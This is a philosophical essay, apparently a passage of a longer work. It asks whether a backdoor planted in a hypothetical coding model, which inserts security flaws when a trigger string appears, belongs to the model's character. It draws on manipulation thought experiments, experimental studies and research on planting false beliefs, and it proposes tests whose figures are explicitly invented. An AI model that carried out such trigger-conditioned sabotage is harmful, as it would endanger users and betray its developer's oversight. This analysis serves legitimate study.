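But monitoring is less important than Yaffe's comparison suggests. In a typical Frankfurt case, named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, a neuroscientist monitors a man's brain and is ready to make him choose a certain way. The man makes that choice unaided, and many philosophers think he is responsible for it, though he couldn't have chosen otherwise. De Marco and Cyr therefore suggest that a manipulator must actually have intervened for the victim to be excused. This requirement doesn't help the honest developer, which did intervene when it post-trained M. More damagingly for the view, Sally seems innocent even if her manipulators are dead, so a victim can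 be excused without a manipulator who is still monitoring her.

Yaffe's view could be amended to allow for a manipulator as powerful as Diana, who does all the tracking while she plans. An ordinary poisoner can't foresee everything that will happen to M or come back to fix it.

### A machine that nobody controls

Xiaofei Liu defends manipulator-focused views by arguing that people like Natalie are a bigger problem for the rival view. *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* (De Marco 2022) quotes Liu's version of Plum, who grows up surrounded by random radio signals from a machine that no agent designed or controls. The signals shape Plum's character and values and prompt him to think in particular ways, but by chance he thinks just like an ordinary person and meets the compatibilist's conditions for responsibility. He kills White under the influence of the signals.

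Liu poses a dilemma for defenders of bypassing. If the machine excuses Plum, then ordinary causes excuse everyone in a deterministic world, since they don't differ from the machine in any relevant way, and compatibilism has to be given up. If the machine doesn't excuse Plum, we can put a manipulator at the controls and leave everything else the same. A bypassing view would then have to hold the manipulated Plum responsible too, which is the hard line it was meant to avoid. Liu concludes that the Plum influenced by the machine is responsible.

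Pretraining is a little like growing up near this machine. Thousands of people wrote the web for their own reasons, and hardly any were trying to shape M. If the accidental backdoor is foreign to M because M had no control over the data that produced it, then almost everything else M learned is foreign too. Liu's position avoids this overreach by treating the accidental backdoor the same way as the rest of what M learned.

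De Marco replies that Liu's story can be filled out in very different ways. In a strong version, the signals suddenly and radically transform Plum, so that a killing he could never have wanted becomes attractive to him and he can't bring himself to do otherwise. Ordinary causes rarely have this effect, so we can excuse this Plum without excusing everyone. In a weak version, the signals only prompt Plum, as a provoking remark from a friend might. This Plum is responsible, and De Marco thinks it isn't hard to accept that he would still be responsible if a manipulator had sent the signals. Each half of Liu's dilemma relies on a different version of the story.

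De Marco replies that what matters is how the influence works and how much it changes. Both are the same in all four copies of M. The backdoor lies somewhere between his two versions, because it reverses M's conduct on triggered requests and leaves the rest unchanged. He allows for intermediate cases and suggests that responsibility may decrease as the change becomes more severe. He also thinks, as in Judith's case, that it matters whether an agent has had a chance to deal with what someone implanted, and none of the four copies has had that chance.

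De Marco also considers a manipulator who gives Plum weak nudges throughout his life, until one of them leads him to kill White. Poisoning is similar in that each poisoned document changes M's weights only slightly, and the backdoor is the combined effect of those changes. De Marco is unsure what people would think of the nudged Plum. He notes that we could describe the same life as a series of choices that Plum controlled and the manipulator only mildly influenced. We can't describe M's training that way, because M made no choices between one poisoned document and the next.

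### Acting on someone else's plan

Buckareff (2025) gives another reason to think that manipulators matter. In *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, Buckareff argues that when neuroscientists press a button just before Plum deliberates, Plum doesn't decide anything intentionally, let alone freely.

The argument starts from a standard theory of action, on which what a person does is intentional only if her own mental states, such as desires and intentions, cause it in the right way. Donald Davidson's example of a nervous climber shows why the theory needs the phrase "in the right way". The climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and realises that he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire caused the movement, but he didn't drop the man intentionally.

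The route from intention to action can also go wrong by passing through another agent. Christopher Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who works out what someone intends to do and then chooses to produce the matching movements. The person's body moves just as he intended, but the neurophysiologist decides whether it moves. Buckareff thinks the button press is similar. Plum sets out to make up his mind, but the neuroscientists, rather than Plum, then guide the process to the result they want.

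If we extended this argument to M, the triggered flaws in the outsider's copy would be the outsider's doing and not M's acts. In the accidental copy, nobody else planned the flaws, so they could still be M's acts. Models with identical weights would then differ in whether the same flaws could count as their own acts.

However, the outsider isn't present when the string appears. Buckareff restricts the argument to direct manipulation and mostly sets aside agents like Ernie, whose manipulators finished their work long before he acts. *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* attributes a similar distinction to Fischer, who allows that Plum can be responsible if the manipulators intervene only at the beginning of his life, but not if they intervene directly and immediately. Poisoning during pretraining is closer to an intervention at the beginning of a life.

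Buckareff does allow that a manipulator can work through a device. A surgeon could implant a device programmed to carry out the surgeon's intentions, and it would undermine the patient's agency by proxy. M's backdoor might seem to be such a device, left behind to carry out the outsider's intentions.

This comparison has a weakness. Buckareff classifies a process by the objects and causal powers active in it. When a project containing the string arrives, all four copies run the same calculation with identical weights, and the outsider adds nothing at that point. By this standard, it is hard to see how M could be acting in one copy and not in another. The backdoor is also part of M's weights, whereas the surgeon adds the device to an existing patient.

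Buckareff contrasts intruders with a helpful implant. If Plum had brain damage, a reliable device might take over from the damaged tissue and let him make decisions again. Someone else designed the device, but it is integrated with the rest of Plum and helps him pursue his own goals. M's careful habits could be like this, even though the developer designed them. The backdoor doesn't seem to serve any goal that M otherwise shows, but that is just as true in the accidental copy. So Buckareff's contrast may separate M's careful habits from the backdoor, but it depends on how each fits with the rest of M rather than who installed it.

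### Teachers and brainwashers

Daniel Dennett credited Mele with a Default Responsibility Principle, on which people are responsible for the state they are in unless somebody else is. In a reply that the website Information Philosopher quotes alongside Dennett's passage, Mele rejects the principle and says that sometimes nobody is responsible for an agent's state. Dennett's principle would make the accidental copy responsible for having its backdoor, because there was no culprit. Mele's position is more plausible here, since the absence of a culprit gave M no more control over its training than the other copies had.

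Dennett says we can pass responsibility to brainwashers because they are foresighted agents who manipulate us for their own ends. But teachers also plan how to influence us for their own ends, which include making us reliable moral agents. Dennett asks how we can tell good education from propaganda and brainwashing. Manipulator-focused views need an answer, or they will imply that the values we were raised with are as foreign to us as Sally's new values are to her. They need one even more for M, because its developer planned and produced its careful character and keeps it in place.

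Good intentions aren't enough to make something education. Mele's manipulators make Chuck charitable overnight, and this is still brainwashing even if they mean well.

Openness is a more promising test. A good teacher can usually explain what she is doing without spoiling the lesson, while a brainwasher often has to keep the procedure secret. M's developer could publish its methods for making M careful, and M would be just as careful afterwards. The outsider needs secrecy mainly because the developer would otherwise remove the backdoor. Telling M about the backdoor in a conversation wouldn't change its weights. So the test distinguishes honest from dishonest treatment of the developer and its users, but we learn much less about M from it.

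Perhaps education also leaves people better able to think for themselves. M's ordinary training may do something like this, since it lets M explain what is wrong with code, including code the developer wrote. The backdoor prevents M from using that ability properly when the string appears. But nobody brainwashed the accidental copy, and innocent tutorials had the same effect on it.

*Freedom and Indoctrination* (Garnett, 2015) argues that a kind of freedom called social autonomy explains what is wrong with both ordinary indoctrination and the more fanciful manipulation cases. If this freedom depends on an agent's relations with other people, then two internally identical agents could differ in it, and the outsider's copy might lack freedom that the accidental copy has. This may be the most reasonable use for the idea behind manipulator-focused views. But being subject to someone else's will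 doesn't settle which dispositions are one's own. For example, a prisoner's love for his children is still his own even if guards control his whole day.

### Consent, authority and purpose

Who installed the backdoor affects who should answer for any damage, whether or not the backdoor is M's own. The developer has the authority to train M, and the outsider doesn't. The insider has access to the data but no permission to use it this way. With the accidental copy, the question is whether the developer chose its data carefully enough.

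Consent matters too, mainly the consent of the people who use M. They agreed to work with a careful coding assistant, and none of the four copies is careful when the string appears. We can't use M's own consent to distinguish the backdoor from its careful habits, because M didn't consent to the training that produced either.

The backdoor also conflicts with the declared purpose of M's training, which was to produce an assistant that writes sound code. This is true even of the copy in which the developer installed the backdoor. The company had the authority to decide what M should be, but it built a different model from the one it described to its customers.

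All of these facts could change while the disposition stayed the same. Suppose a security team asks the developer for a model with a known backdoor so that it can practise detecting backdoors. The developer adds the same documents to the data, labels the model clearly and never lets customers use it. The installer now has authority, everyone involved has agreed, and the model was made to have the backdoor. This fifth copy has the same weights as the other four, so it behaves the same way. Nobody has done anything wrong, but we have as much reason as before to ask whether the flaws express anything that M stands for.

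## What do people judge when one agent has been manipulated by another?

Arguments about manipulation usually start from an intuition, such as that Sally is innocent, and philosophers then disagree about what prompted it. Defenders of manipulator-focused views think we are responding to the psychologists' plan, defenders of bypassing to the way the psychologists changed her, and incompatibilists to the fact that causes beyond her control settled what she did. We may not be able to tell who is right by introspection. Sripada (2011), in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, points out that people are often poor judges of what produced their reactions, and that two readers can imagine the same story quite differently. Experimenters have therefore changed the stories one detail at a time and collected judgments from people who have no theory to defend.

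### Bill and Dr Z

Sripada gave 240 people a story about Bill, who sees a woman he hates while she is jogging in the park. He thinks calmly about what to do, kills her, and wholeheartedly endorses it afterwards. Dr Z, an expert in indoctrination, also hates her. When Bill was a baby, Dr Z planned to take him from an orphanage and raise him to want her dead, having already done the same with five other children. Half the participants read that Dr Z carried out the plan. The other half read that another family adopted Bill at the last minute and that he came to hate the woman by chance.

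The share of people who agreed that Bill killed her of his own free will was 91% when Dr Z had done nothing and 36% when Dr Z had raised him.

The participants also rated statements about two kinds of damage to Bill. Some were about corrupted information, for example that Bill had false beliefs about the woman or never learned that killing her was wrong. Others were about deep-self discordance, a mismatch between what someone does and what he is like deep down. People who saw more damage of either kind were less likely to think Bill was free. In Sripada's statistical model, these judgements accounted for 82% of the difference that Dr Z made to people's views of Bill's freedom and responsibility. The remaining difference was not statistically significant.

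Another 120 people read the version in which Dr Z raised Bill, with a final paragraph added to explain that Bill had learned right from wrong, knew the truth about the woman, felt no irresistible impulse, and had core values that permitted killing her. Of these readers, 66% agreed that he killed her of his own free will. Dr Z controlled Bill's childhood in both versions, so Sripada concludes that people don't much mind where someone's values came from. He thinks they excuse Bill when they believe the upbringing damaged his ability to judge or to act on what he really values.

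### Which judgement comes first?

Two of the three deep-self statements mention Dr Z. One is that the real Bill didn't truly want to kill the woman and did it only because Dr Z wanted him to. Anyone who has just read that Dr Z had no influence on Bill will reject this, whatever they think Bill is like deep down. These two statements also explained more of the free-will ratings than the third, which is only about whether the killing reflects the kind of person Bill truly is. Some of the effect attributed to Bill's deep self in the model may therefore just come from the presence of Dr Z.

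Björnsson argues in *Outsourcing the deep self* that most of the effect of manipulation doesn't depend on worries about the deep self. On this account, people notice that something outside Bill's control ultimately explains the killing, and this makes them doubt both that he was free and that the killing reflects who he is. The two doubts would then occur together even if neither caused the other. If so, the everyday idea of what someone is "really like" already depends partly on their history, because people consider where someone's motives came from before deciding whether those motives are truly their own.

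Cova, in *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start*, defends the deep-self explanation. People answer vague questions about a person's true self imprecisely, and Cova's simulations suggest that this imprecision could hide part of a real effect. Cova also tests a prediction that doesn't depend on this kind of statistical model. Earlier research found that people more readily believe that someone is good deep down than that someone is bad deep down. So if the deep self matters, manipulation should affect judgments of responsibility less for a good act than for a bad one. Cova rewrote the story so that Bill saves the woman, and reports results that support the prediction. These results suggest that readers would discount the manipulated Chuck's charitable deeds less than the murder Sally commits.

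The ratings also suggest that people can think an act is unfree without thinking it is foreign to the agent. Among those who read the original story, in which Dr Z brings up Bill, only 38% on average agreed with the deep-self statements, although barely a third said that Bill acted of his own free will. Their average answer still leaned towards holding him morally responsible.

### A pill in the coffee

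Bill's story changes several things at once, since Dr Z both wants the woman dead and controls everything Bill learns. In *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, Murray and Lombrozo (2017) tried to separate features like these in seven experiments with 480 people each.

In one of their six stories, a tourist who dislikes New Yorkers drops a pill from the top of a Manhattan skyscraper into a businessman's coffee at an outdoor bistro. The drug makes the businessman desperately want to kill someone. He jumps up and knocks over the table, and a man called Cedric falls backwards onto his head and dies. In a contrasting version, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman kills Cedric because he would rather kill someone than be scalded.

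The researchers then changed the pigeon case into the murderous tourist case one step at a time. Three of the steps made no significant difference to the businessman's responsibility: replacing the pigeon with a human, having the tourist drop the nut on purpose, and having him foresee that the businessman would jump up. The other steps did. The table gives average ratings across all six stories for cases where the second person intended the death. Each rating combines judgements about causation, free will, moral responsibility and blame on a seven-point scale.

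| Change to the first link in the chain | Victim's responsibility before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The tourist intends the businessman to jump up, where before he only foresaw it | 5.83 | 5.47 |
| He also intends Cedric's death | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| He brings the death about with the drug, where before he used a nut | 5.42 | 3.63 |
| All the steps at once, from the pigeon to the tourist with the drug | 5.74 | 3.52 |

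Murray and Lombrozo also report that, once the other factors are set aside, the whole package explains 25% of the variation in the ratings, the drug 13%, and intending the businessman's reaction 2%. These figures include the cases in which the second link did not intend the death. Intending the death had no significant overall effect, and it lowered the businessman's rating only when he wanted Cedric dead too.

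Even these small effects of intention may have little to do with manipulation. In several of the experiments, the tourist's rating fell when the businessman intended the death, though the businessman can't have influenced someone who acted before him. People seem to hold each person in a chain somewhat less responsible when another shares the same aim. The first person affected the second person's rating significantly more than the other way round only in the two experiments that included the drug. The researchers conclude that bypassing distinguishes manipulation from other ways in which people's intentions combine.

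They also think this weakens the argument against compatibilism. Among the cases in which the second person intended the death, the second person's average rating fell below the midpoint only when the first person bypassed his normal reasoning, and determinism by itself doesn't bypass anyone's reasoning. An incompatibilist could cite Ernie's case, which involves no bypassing, but would then need a reason to think people find Ernie innocent too.

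### A famine, planned or accidental

Phillips and Shaw's *Manipulating morality* reports the experiments closest to the four copies of M, because they keep the manipulated people's situation fixed and change what somebody else intended. A government destroys farm machinery and food stores, causing a severe shortage. Some hungry industrial workers hear that a village across the border has plenty of food, so they raid it and kill innocent people. In one version the government caused the shortage so that the workers would attack, and in the other it caused the shortage by mistake. The workers know nothing about the government's plans in either version.

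The 78 participants blamed the workers less when the government had planned the attack. Their average agreement that the workers deserved blame was 4.35 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.32 when the shortage was an accident.

These two governments differ in many ways, so Phillips and Shaw ran a second experiment with 334 people in which the government always meant the workers to attack a particular village. People blamed the workers slightly more when they attacked a different village (4.27) than when they attacked the intended one (3.89), even though the government's behaviour and the workers' hunger were the same in both versions. People blamed the government equally in both, so it is unlikely that the workers who followed the plan seemed less guilty simply because the government had taken a larger share of the blame. The participants seem to disagree a little with De Marco and Cyr,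 who find Sally no guiltier when the psychologists had the wrong address.

A further experiment, with 300 people and four different stories, tested whether people had imagined that a deliberate famine would be worse. Participants thought the situation did as much to cause the immoral act whether or not someone had arranged it. But they agreed much more strongly that the other party had *made* the victims do it when that party had acted on purpose (5.27 compared with 3.51). This judgement explained part of the drop in blame. The researchers think people see the workers as under the government's control from a distance, even though the workers face exactly the same pressures either way.

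### From what people think to what is true

A defender of manipulator-focused views could say that people have noticed a real relation between the government and the workers. A critic could say that people are treating a plan as if it were an extra force, even though the workers had exactly the same options in both cases. The data are consistent with both interpretations. They show that the government's intention changes people's judgement, and partly how it does so, but not whether it ought to.

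The findings can still weaken an argument by showing that people have its starting intuition for the wrong reason. If people excuse Bill because they assume he never learned that murder is wrong, their reaction is poor evidence about a version of Bill who did learn it. Sripada uses the results this way against incompatibilists. Philosophers' own intuitions are open to the same doubt, since Björnsson notes that compatibilists and incompatibilists may each unknowingly concentrate on the features of a case that suit their theory.

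The experiments also have ordinary limits. All three sets recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Murray and Lombrozo excluded between 121 and 202 further people from each experiment, mostly because they failed a simple question about the story or had already taken part from the same internet address. Most of the questions concern freedom or blame, and only the deep-self statements come close to measuring whether people think an act is someone's own.

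The manipulated agents that participants judged were nearly always human. It is unclear whether researchers have since repeated the famine experiments, or asked the public whom they blame when somebody has hacked, poisoned or deliberately misdesigned an AI system.

### Predictions for the outsider's copy and the accidental copy

Suppose experimenters described two of the copies of M to the public, the one that a stranger poisoned and the one that picked up the same flaws from innocent tutorials. The following is a prediction based on experiments about people, not a finding.

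People would probably blame M less in the outsider's copy. If the famine results carried over unchanged, the difference would be about one point on a seven-point scale. It would be smaller if the outsider had wanted a different kind of flaw, just as being manipulated excused the workers less when they attacked the wrong village.

The larger effect that Murray and Lombrozo found, that of bypassing, should not lead people to judge the two copies differently, because both went through the same training. But a person always did the bypassing in their experiments, so we can't infer from them how people react when an accident does it. Murray and Lombrozo describe a study by Adam Feltz that compared manipulation by an agent with "manipulation" by a brain tumour. Participants excused the victim significantly less when the cause was a tumour, which also suggests that people would blame the accidental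 copy more.

Both predictions assume that people are willing to blame M at all. In some of the stories, the second link in the chain was a non-human, such as a dog startled by the coffee. Non-humans received low ratings even when the first link was equally innocent. Replacing that first link with a scheming human lowered their ratings by only about half a point, compared with more than two points when the second link was human. The researchers suspect that the non-humans' ratings had little room to fall. If people think of M as something like the dog, they may give both copies almost no blame and see hardly any difference between them.

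People's judgments of early M, which had the backdoor before it had a character, are harder to predict. Sripada thinks that stories like Ernie's don't lead people to call the agent unfree, because the agent has no earlier self beneath the one the designer made. Cova suspects that people imagine a true self even in these stories, which would let them treat early M's backdoor as foreign although it came first.

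The research on good and bad deep selves suggests another experiment. Participants would judge a model that writes careless code and ignores its users' interests unless a planted string makes it careful and honest. Its backdoor would be as narrow as M's and its attacker as secretive. If people judge models as they judge one another, they should be less inclined to call this backdoor foreign than M's, and some might say that the string brings out what the model is really like. Their verdict on M would then depend partly on their preference for careful code over sabotage. Anyone citing public opinion as evidence that M's backdoor isn't its own would first need to rule out the influence of that preference.

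## What would make a triggered disposition part of a model's character?

Structural accounts don't depend on M's past or on the public's preference for careful code. On such an account, the backdoor can be foreign to M only because of how it relates to M's other present dispositions. Philosophers have proposed several such relations for people, starting with Harry Frankfurt in 1971.

### Desires about desires

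Frankfurt built his account of free will on the idea that people have desires about their own desires. As Cyr explains the account, a first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as exercise, and a second-order desire is about a first-order one. For example, someone torn between exercising and relaxing may want to be moved by her desire to exercise. Her will is whichever first-order desire actually moves her, and she acts freely if she is free to have the will she wants.

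Frankfurt compared two drug addicts who both crave the drug and take it. One is content with his craving, while the other hates it and struggles against it. The unwilling addict identifies with his desire to abstain, so the craving moves him almost as an outside force would, though it arises in his own body. The two men could have become addicted in exactly the same way.

Gary Watson objected that a second-order desire is just one more desire. If the craving needs support from a higher desire before it counts as the addict's own, it is unclear why the higher desire doesn't need support too. Watson looked instead to people's judgements about what is worth doing, which he called their valuational system. He pointed out that people can be motivated to do things they don't judge worth doing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racket, yet see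 nothing good in doing it.

Later philosophers speak of a deep self, a subset of a person's attitudes that belongs to her in a special way. On these views, she is responsible for an act only if it expresses her deep self. Sripada (2016) thinks earlier versions demand too much of the agent and proposes a more minimal one to explain how people can be responsible for spontaneous, weak-willed and out-of-character acts. So even if M's flawed code is out of character, a deep-self theorist may still count it as M's.

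On Watson's view, the values M shows in ordinary conversations don't support planting flaws. On Frankfurt's, M resembles the unwilling addict, except that it doesn't struggle against the disposition. Both views can therefore count the careful habits as part of M's character and exclude the backdoor, even though M chose neither. They avoid the overreach problem and imply the same conclusion about early M, late M and every copy, whoever poisoned it.

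They also help to show which of M's conflicting dispositions is foreign to its character. M's carefulness comes with judgements that condemn sabotage, while the backdoor, as far as we know, comes with no judgement about careful code.

Frankfurt's conditions concern an agent's make-up at the time of the act, and M writes its flaws in conversations that contain the string. If the string also changes what M judges worth doing, M's values at that moment might support the flaw. Frankfurt's account would then make the sabotage M's own, even if an attacker had planted those values. To apply the account, we have to know what M values while the string is present, as well as what it says in conversations without the string.

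### Information that reaches the rest of the mind

In *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, Levy argues that our acts express who we are as moral agents only when we are conscious of the facts that give those acts their moral character. He relies on the global workspace view, on which conscious information is available to many parts of the mind at once. A person's other attitudes can then respond to the information and lead her not to act. If the information never reaches those attitudes, they cannot do this, so we should not read the act as her considered stance.

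Levy writes about people, and he thinks consciousness matters largely because it integrates information and lets people respond flexibly. We can apply this to M without claiming that M is conscious. When M writes a flaw, we can ask whether the information that it is a flaw reaches the processes that produce M's usual warnings. If it doesn't, M's carefulness could not have prevented the flaw. Someone who thinks consciousness matters for its own sake will not accept this substitute for consciousness.

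As Caruso notes, Levy also believes that luck prevents anyone from ever being morally responsible. So his claim about consciousness is about what our concept of responsibility requires, and he doesn't think meeting this one requirement is enough.

Implicit attitudes are a closer match for a backdoor. Many people who sincerely believe in equality still show a slight bias in experiments, for instance by favouring men for jobs. Levy argues in *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility* that these attitudes lie somewhere between associations and beliefs. They are too sophisticated to be mere associations. For example, people will pay more for clothes that a celebrity they like has worn, but less if the clothes have since been washed, even though most people have pleasant associations with laundry. But implicit attitudes don't support some inferences that any belief would. In one experiment,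 a label reading "not poison" still bothered people, because the process behind their reaction did not register the "not". Levy calls such states "patchy endorsements" because they figure in only some kinds of inference and respond to only some kinds of evidence.

In a second post, *Implicit bias and moral responsibility*, Levy explains why patchiness might excuse someone. He understands control as a systematic sensitivity to reasons, which doesn't have to be deliberate. A great tennis player adjusts to the surface, the weather and her opponent, mostly without noticing. But an employer whose implicit attitudes lead him to choose a less qualified man over a better qualified woman is insensitive to the considerations that make his choice sexist. Levy concludes that the employer lacks control over the sexism of his choice.

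M adapts each flaw to the project, so it responds to many of the project's details. But these details affect only which flaw it writes. If M sabotages an insulin pump as readily as a card game, then what makes the sabotage terrible plays no part in causing it, and M's sensitivity to detail is like that of Levy's employer, who can read a CV perfectly well.

In *Am I a racist?*, Levy also asks whether people with egalitarian beliefs but biased implicit attitudes are racists, which is a question about character rather than blame. He considers accounts that define racism by beliefs, by behaviour or by feelings, and argues that none of them supports calling such people racists. One could argue similarly that M is a careful assistant with a dangerous fault rather than a malicious assistant.

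Other philosophers think Levy excuses too much. Nomy Arpaly and Angela Smith hold that people can be responsible for conduct even when they are unaware of their reasons for it. Arpaly's best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong. Many readers think the act shows his real decency anyway. If a bad act can also show someone's character even when they believe it is wrong, then M's condemnation of sabotage doesn't prove that the sabotage is foreign to it. But Huck's sympathy for Jim has grown over weeks of friendship and affects how Huck treats him in many situations, whereas the backdoor affects only triggered code.

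### Sleepwalkers, alternate identities and Rosa

Levy discusses the real case of Kenneth Parks, who drove several miles to his parents-in-law's house and killed his mother-in-law, apparently while sleepwalking. A jury acquitted him, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal. Parks drove a car, which takes skill, but didn't respond to his victim's cries. Levy argues that Parks was carrying out well-learned routines that his values had no chance to interrupt. M's sabotage looks similar, because it is skilled but indiscriminate.

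The comparison fails in one respect, because sleep impaired Parks generally, and anyone who had tried to talk to him would probably have noticed. When the string is present, M can still discuss the project, follow complicated instructions and explain its code. If it can do all this but can't take account of the flaw it has just written, its impairment is much more selective than a sleepwalker's.

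A person with dissociative identity disorder has two or more distinct identities, often with gaps in memory between them. M's string might similarly bring out a second character, but an alternate identity typically has its own memories, tastes and relationships, and shows them in many situations, while M's story includes only one unusual kind of behaviour. We would need to see M's opinions, manner and aims change too before a second character explained more than a simple link between a string and a flaw. Philosophers also disagree about whether the human identities are separate agents, so even a close match would not settle who was responsible.

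Rosa, the hypnotised pharmacist, is still the closest parallel. However, some psychologists think hypnotised people are largely playing along with what they believe the hypnotist expects. If so, real post-hypnotic acts may owe more to the subject's own wishes than Rosa's does. People also sometimes make up reasons for what they did under suggestion, so if M defended its flawed code by claiming it ran faster, we couldn't assume that M wrote it that way for speed.

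### Honest at work, a cheat at cards

Human character is full of narrow dispositions, so the backdoor could be part of M's character despite being so narrow. A mountaineer who is calm on a cliff may be too timid to disagree with her boss. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested thousands of American schoolchildren and found that a child's honesty in one kind of situation poorly predicted the child's honesty in another. The philosopher John Doris argues from such research that people mostly have local traits, such as being honest in a certain kind of test, rather than broad ones like honesty.

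We would still attribute the cheating to the card player even though he behaves well at the office. So if M's backdoor is foreign to M, there must be some reason besides the narrow condition that triggers it.

On some accounts, character consists of narrow dispositions. Holroyd, in *What Do We Want from a Model of Implicit Cognition?*, compares five views of implicit bias and finds all of them inadequate. In one of these views, Edouard Machery's, biases are parts of traits, and a trait is a disposition to think and behave in certain ways. If M's trustworthiness is a trait in this sense, the backdoor is one of the many small dispositions that determine how trustworthy M is. A poisoned M is then less trustworthy than a clean one, even if it sincerely condemns sabotage.

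Levy's distinction between beliefs and implicit attitudes faces a similar objection. According to *A Patchier Picture Still*, Levy has to claim that every belief is more responsive to evidence than any implicit attitude, and that the gap between them is significant. The paper argues that many implicit attitudes respond to evidence, while some ordinary beliefs respond rather poorly. If responsiveness is a matter of degree in people, we shouldn't expect a sharp boundary in M between its own values and everything else.

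Still, the man who cheats at cards differs from M. We can usually connect his cheating to something else about him. Perhaps he hates losing or thinks rules don't matter in games, and either would lead us to expect other behaviour, such as sulking after a defeat. He will probably also cheat less when the other players are watching closely. A string of characters gives M no reason to sabotage anyone, and in the case as described, the sabotage has no connection to anything else M does. We therefore need to examine how the disposition fits with the rest of M.

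### Five tests

These views suggest five tests, each of which researchers could at least begin to carry out.

1. Shared machinery: whether the backdoor works through the processes that M uses to decide how to treat its users, or bypasses them.
2. Reach beyond the trigger: whether the disposition shows up in any form when the string is absent.
3. Sensitivity to reasons: whether M, once triggered, takes account of considerations for and against planting a flaw.
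4. Self-knowledge: whether M can say that it has the disposition, and when it would act on it.
5. Endorsement: whether M's other values support the disposition or condemn it, with and without the string.

The table gives one possible measurement for each. All of the figures are invented, like M's flaw rates of 0.2% and 95%.

| Test | Measurement | Result if the backdoor is cut off from M | Result if it is integrated |
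|---|---|---|---|
| Shared machinery | How often M warns users about insecure habits after researchers disable the part of the network behind the flaws (90% before) | 90% | 35% |
| Reach | How often M misses a serious flaw when reviewing code without the string (4% for an unpoisoned twin) | 4% | 15% |
| Reasons | How often triggered M plants a flaw in software for an insulin pump | 95% | 20% |
| Self-knowledge | M's estimate of how often it would plant a flaw if the string were present | 0.2% | 90% |
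| Endorsement | How often M condemns the flaw when someone points it out, with the string still present | 97% | 5% |

The first test has to concern more than coding skill, because M can't write a subtle flaw without using that skill, just as Parks couldn't drive without using his knowledge of driving. But if disabling the backdoor also made M stop warning its users, that would suggest that the flaws depend on the same process by which M attends to users' security.

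The test of reach needs an unpoisoned twin because we can learn little from M's ordinary flaw rate alone. At a rate of 0.2%, we would expect about 20 flaws in 10,000 responses, but the count would often vary by four or five by chance. We would therefore have trouble noticing a leak from the backdoor that added only five flaws. Code review might reveal a leak more clearly.

For the third test, Levy mentions hiring studies that offer a useful method. Participants chose a man over a woman and cited his better qualifications. When researchers swapped the qualifications, participants still chose the man and cited whatever he now had. Researchers could similarly keep M's string and project fixed and change one reason at a time. M might hold back when a flaw could kill someone, or when an expert is about to check the code. The first would suggest some remaining concern for users and the second a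 plan, but either would show that M's behavior is more than a reflex.

The description of M already settles two of the five tests. M plants flaws at the same rate whatever its user explains, and it sincerely says that it would never plant them, so the backdoor seems disconnected from M's sensitivity to reasons and from its self-knowledge. The other three tests could go either way.

If the machinery is shared but the remaining tests all give the first result, Frankfurt and Watson would still have grounds to call the backdoor foreign, because M condemns it even while the string is present. Levy would too, because M's objections never affect the act. The shared machinery would matter little, much as a surgeon's tremor isn't part of her skill even though both move the same hand.

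Suppose M condemns the flaw 97% of the time without the string and only 5% of the time with it. Someone who judges M by its conduct in the triggered conversation, as Talbert would, has a good case that the flaw expresses what M values there. Others will judge M by its ordinary character and say that the string has brought out a different one. The two sides can accept all the same measurements and still disagree about what was measured.

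A third M might plant flaws in only 20% of insulin pumps, yet condemn every flaw it plants. It would resemble a weak-willed person. Sripada designed his account to hold such people responsible, while Frankfurt would compare them to the unwilling addict. Adding up the tests that a model passes and fails would hide these disagreements, because philosophers differ over which test is decisive. Self-knowledge is probably the least reliable of the five as a general requirement. Envious people often don't know that they are envious, but we usually still consider the envy theirs.

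### Learning to measure depth from cakes

Nobody has yet run all five tests on a model like M, but researchers have developed something similar for planted beliefs. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, set out to measure belief depth, the degree to which a planted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary pretraining. They used three criteria:

- Generality: the model uses the fact in tasks and reasoning that are only indirectly related to it.
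- Robustness: the belief survives when the model examines it or someone argues against it.
- Internal representation: the model's internal activity for the planted claim resembles its activity for true statements.

The researchers planted 24 false facts in a model with 70 billion weights. Some were plausible, such as an invented recent news event, and others were absurd, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. In one example, the model learned that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. The researchers could then ask it, without mentioning the baking temperature, to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.

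They compared three ways of planting a fact: stating it persuasively in the prompt, editing the parts of the network associated with it, and training the model further on artificial documents. The training used 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, that treated the fact as true, along with an equal amount of ordinary web text. Direct editing did badly throughout. Prompted models used the facts in related tasks but often gave them up in an argument. Models trained on documents mostly kept them, even after a warning that someone had recently trained them on something false and through four rounds of debate with another model. Letting the models reason for longer made almost no difference.

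The most absurd facts were an exception. A model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a passage that stated it. The belief generalized somewhat but was still brittle, so a single test would have been misleading.

The evidence from inside the models was also mixed. Slocum and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers meant to distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity. Ordinary probes classified most of the facts planted by training as true. In a harder test on a smaller model, the researchers searched for any consistent difference between planted falsehoods and truths. They found one for most of the planted facts, though not for the most plausible. They caution that "distinguishability does not necessarily imply disbelief", because a probe may pick up incidental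 features of the training documents, such as how often they express surprise. The same caution applies to evidence about shared machinery. If M's backdoor leaves a distinctive mark inside the network, the mark could result from how the attacker planted the backdoor, not from a conflict between the backdoor and the rest of M.

A belief about cakes that came from fake documents is as artificial as M's backdoor, yet it can become nearly as well integrated as ordinary knowledge. So whether someone planted a disposition doesn't settle how well integrated it is, as structural accounts would lead us to expect. When Slocum and colleagues left out the steps that confined the planted fact to relevant contexts, including the use of ordinary web text, their models brought it up in answer to unrelated questions. People don't do this with things they genuinely believe, so a disposition can be M's own without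 appearing everywhere.

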